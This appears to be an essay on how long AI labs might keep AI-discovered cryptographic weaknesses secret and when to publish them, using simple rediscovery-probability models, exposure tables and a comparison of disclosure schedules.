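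On 23 November Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, and OpenAI released its own later the same day. VP ≠ VNP is an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that had been open since the late 1970s. It says that computing the permanent of a table of numbers takes far more additions and multiplications than computing its close relative, the determinant. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, thought the two proofs' techniques looked similar. Anthropic proved that the number of operations must grow at least as fast as exp(c(log n)^(4/3)) for some constant c, while OpenAI's exponent was 5/4, a slightly weaker result. If OpenAI had copied Anthropic's paper, it would probably have matched the stronger bound.

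Labs choose when to release a proof, so the shared publication date doesn't show that they found their proofs on the same day. OpenAI may have had its proof for weeks and published when it saw that Anthropic had gone first. Even so, Anthropic's lead was at most a few hours when it published. A lab that keeps a result secret can likewise be wrong to think that no other lab has it.

We can't infer from these cases how long an unpublished break will stay secret. Everyone in complexity theory knew that VP ≠ VNP was worth attempting, and most believed it. By contrast, a cryptographic weakness may not exist, and people looking for one have to choose among many schemes and kinds of attack. The cases are also famous because the dates coincided. If AI produced 400 notable results and each took five years on average to rediscover, we would still expect one or two to be rediscovered within a week. A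 couple of coincidences are therefore compatible with most results going years without being rediscovered.

The withheld findings are better evidence of how quickly a weakness can be rediscovered. If OpenAI and Anthropic found the same one, rediscovery took months at most. But neither company says they did, and they may have found different weaknesses in different schemes. Both also used unreleased models, so an attacker without a comparable model might need much longer.

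### A simple model of rediscovery

If someone is equally likely to rediscover a method in any month, and rediscovery takes T years on average, the chance that someone has found it within t years is 1 − e^(−t/T).

| Mean time to rediscovery (T) | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 39% | 63% | 86% | 98% |
| 5 years | 10% | 18% | 33% | 55% |
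| 20 years | 2% | 5% | 10% | 18% |

The most important US federal systems have about four years to replace their key exchange. If T is one year, a secret will almost certainly not last four years. If T is five years, the secret is still slightly more likely than not to get out before then. But half the systems may have switched by the time it gets out, so secrecy can be useful even if it doesn't last the full four years.

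To compare the options, suppose that organisations replace a weak signature scheme at a steady pace over four years, and that anyone who rediscovers the method is an attacker who uses it at once. If the lab publishes immediately, the average system still uses the weak scheme for two years after attackers have the method. Publication might also frighten organisations into finishing sooner, say in 2.5 years. The table shows the average number of years a system is exposed.

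| What the lab does | Time to migrate | Exposure if T = 1 year | Exposure if T = 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes the method, and nobody hurries | 4 years | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Publishes the method, and people hurry | 2.5 years | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Keeps everything secret | 4 years | 1.25 | 0.44 |
| Names the scheme but withholds the method, and people hurry | 2.5 years | 0.62 | 0.18 |

If T is one year, publishing immediately does about as well as total secrecy, provided it gets people to migrate in 2.5 years. If T is five years, publication would have to cut the migration to about 11 months to do as well, which is hardly plausible. In this example, naming the scheme while withholding the method does better than either. Naming it would help other researchers find the attack, but even if that halved T, exposure would be 0.85 years in the one-year case and 0.33 years in the five-year case, still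 below the figures for total secrecy.

These results depend on a warning alone making people hurry. If people hurry only when they can see a working attack, withholding the method has less of an advantage.

The model's other assumptions are also open to challenge:

- **A constant rate.** AI models are improving, so rediscovery probably gets easier. If the rate starts at one in five years and doubles every year, the chance of rediscovery within four years is 95%, not 55%. The chance in the first six months is still only 10%, so a quiet start would be misleading.
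- **No theft.** An attacker can steal the method instead of finding it. Constantin (2026), in *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute*, cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic and OpenAI remain vulnerable to state hackers. If T is five years and thieves would take ten years on average to steal the method, the combined chance over four years rises from 55% to 70%.
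- **Hostile rediscoverers.** Many of the people most likely to find the method work at other AI labs or universities. If only one rediscovery in four is by an attacker and T is one year, the chance that an attacker has found the method within four years falls from 98% to 63%.

An attacker may also rediscover the method without the lab knowing. A university that finds it will probably tell someone, but an intelligence service will use it to read traffic and keep it secret. A lab that has heard of no rediscovery after two years has some reason to think T is longer than it feared, but it can't be sure that attackers lack the method.

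Key exchange is harder, because recorded traffic stays readable after everyone has migrated. Suppose hospitals finish replacing a weak key exchange in year 4, and the last records sent under it must stay private for ten years. To protect every record, a lab would have to keep the method secret until year 14. With T at five years, the chance that someone else has found it by then is 94%. So waiting for every old secret to expire is mostly futile, though it may keep the method from less capable criminals for a while.

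### Four possible schedules

| Schedule | Who decides | What triggers earlier release | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate publication | The lab that found the method | Nothing | Attackers get the method before most people can migrate |
| Fixed deadline | The lab, under a policy it set in advance | A leak, another lab's publication or signs of an attack | The date arrives when few systems are ready |
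| Migration milestones | The lab and outside experts who measure progress | The same events, or migration finishing early | Slow organisations delay publication for everyone |
| Indefinite secrecy | The lab or a government | Nothing, unless someone reopens the decision | Attackers find the method while outsiders can't check or learn from it |

Immediate publication suits attacks on schemes that nobody uses, such as HAWK, and attacks that are far from practical, such as the one on lattices. Bostrom also describes how exceptions can weaken the norm of truthful reporting, which is a reason to publish immediately in other cases too. A lab that gets used to withholding dangerous mathematics may start withholding results that are merely embarrassing or commercially useful. The risk is real, but it is a poor reason to publish a practical attack on systems that people can't yet replace.

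A fixed deadline, like the 90 days Project Zero gives software vendors, is easy to check and hard to postpone quietly. But after 90 days, only about 6% of a four-year migration would be complete. With T at one year, there would still be a 78% chance that nobody else had found the method, so publication would usually give attackers a method they didn't have. A deadline of two or three years would be more sensible, provided the lab names the affected scheme at the start.

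A lab can use milestones to tie publication to what defenders have done. Several possible milestones are already public. *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won’t say where* (BagheeraAltered, 2026), a security newsletter, reports that the certificate authority Let's Encrypt aims to offer quantum-resistant certificates from early February 2027. Cloudflare has brought forward its target for completing its own migration, from 2029 to 2027, and Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities' P-256 keys in March. If the withheld weakness concerns P-256, which nobody has confirmed, a lab could promise to publish the method a set time after the major browsers stop accepting P-256.

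The milestone has to describe important systems that someone can count. Browser makers can measure how many connections use a new key exchange, but nobody has a full list of the world's payment terminals. Waiting for every system to migrate would keep the method secret indefinitely, as the federal domains that still lack DNSSEC suggest. A better rule would be to publish when 90% of a defined group of systems has migrated or on a fixed date, whichever comes first.

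Indefinite secrecy has the longest history, including GCHQ's 24 years of silence about the method now called RSA. It makes most sense when there is no replacement and rediscovery is unlikely. Neither condition seems to hold for the December findings, since the post-quantum standards are ready and two labs found weaknesses within months. In *The Coming CRQC Blackout*, Ivezic asks governments that restrict disclosure of quantum attacks to follow published criteria that lean towards releasing what defenders need to time their migrations. The same rule would suit attacks that run on ordinary computers, and would at least give outsiders a way to ask why a finding was still secret.

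A lab that delays publication needs a way to notice if someone else has the method. An eavesdropper who decrypts recorded traffic leaves no trace on the victim's system. Forging a signature produces a file that somebody might find, and stealing bitcoins leaves a record on a public ledger. Google's researchers acknowledged that the first powerful quantum computers might be "detected on the blockchain rather than announced". But watching the blockchain would catch thieves more often than spies, who would be careful to avoid detection.

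A lab can also release a method in stages. Shevlane and Dafoe note that the central idea helps highly capable readers most, while code helps those who couldn't write it themselves. A lab could show the proof to independent cryptographers early, publish the mathematics once most important systems had switched to a replacement, and release working code last or not at all. OpenAI tried a staged release in 2019 with its language model GPT-2, but two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version before OpenAI had finished releasing it. An AI model that can write an attack from a paper would greatly shorten the time between publishing the mathematics and attackers having working code.

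### The schedule for the withheld findings

By 7 December neither the companies nor the US agencies had announced a schedule for publishing the withheld methods. In their joint statement, OpenAI and Anthropic give no date or condition for release, but they don't promise permanent secrecy either. For now the methods are in effect secret indefinitely, because no one has publicly committed to reconsidering.

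The joint statement also doesn't specify who makes the final decision, and the government has influence over model releases as well as papers. According to Constantin's summary of VandeHei's report, the NSA reviews unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and the administration has rejected or pulled back several. A company that needs approval for its next model has a strong reason to accept the government's view on when to publish an attack. Goldwasser supports delaying disclosure when people need time to assess and fix a problem, but warns against assuming that mathematical discoveries will stay inside a few labs or one country.

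The companies are also withholding the exact discovery dates, which might help rivals guess which generation of models can find the weaknesses. But if both labs found the same weakness, the gap between their discoveries would be the best available clue to T. Without that clue, a bank or a foreign government can't judge whether the method is likely to stay secret until its own migration is finished. The companies could say whether their findings overlap and whether the discoveries were weeks or months apart without describing any attack.
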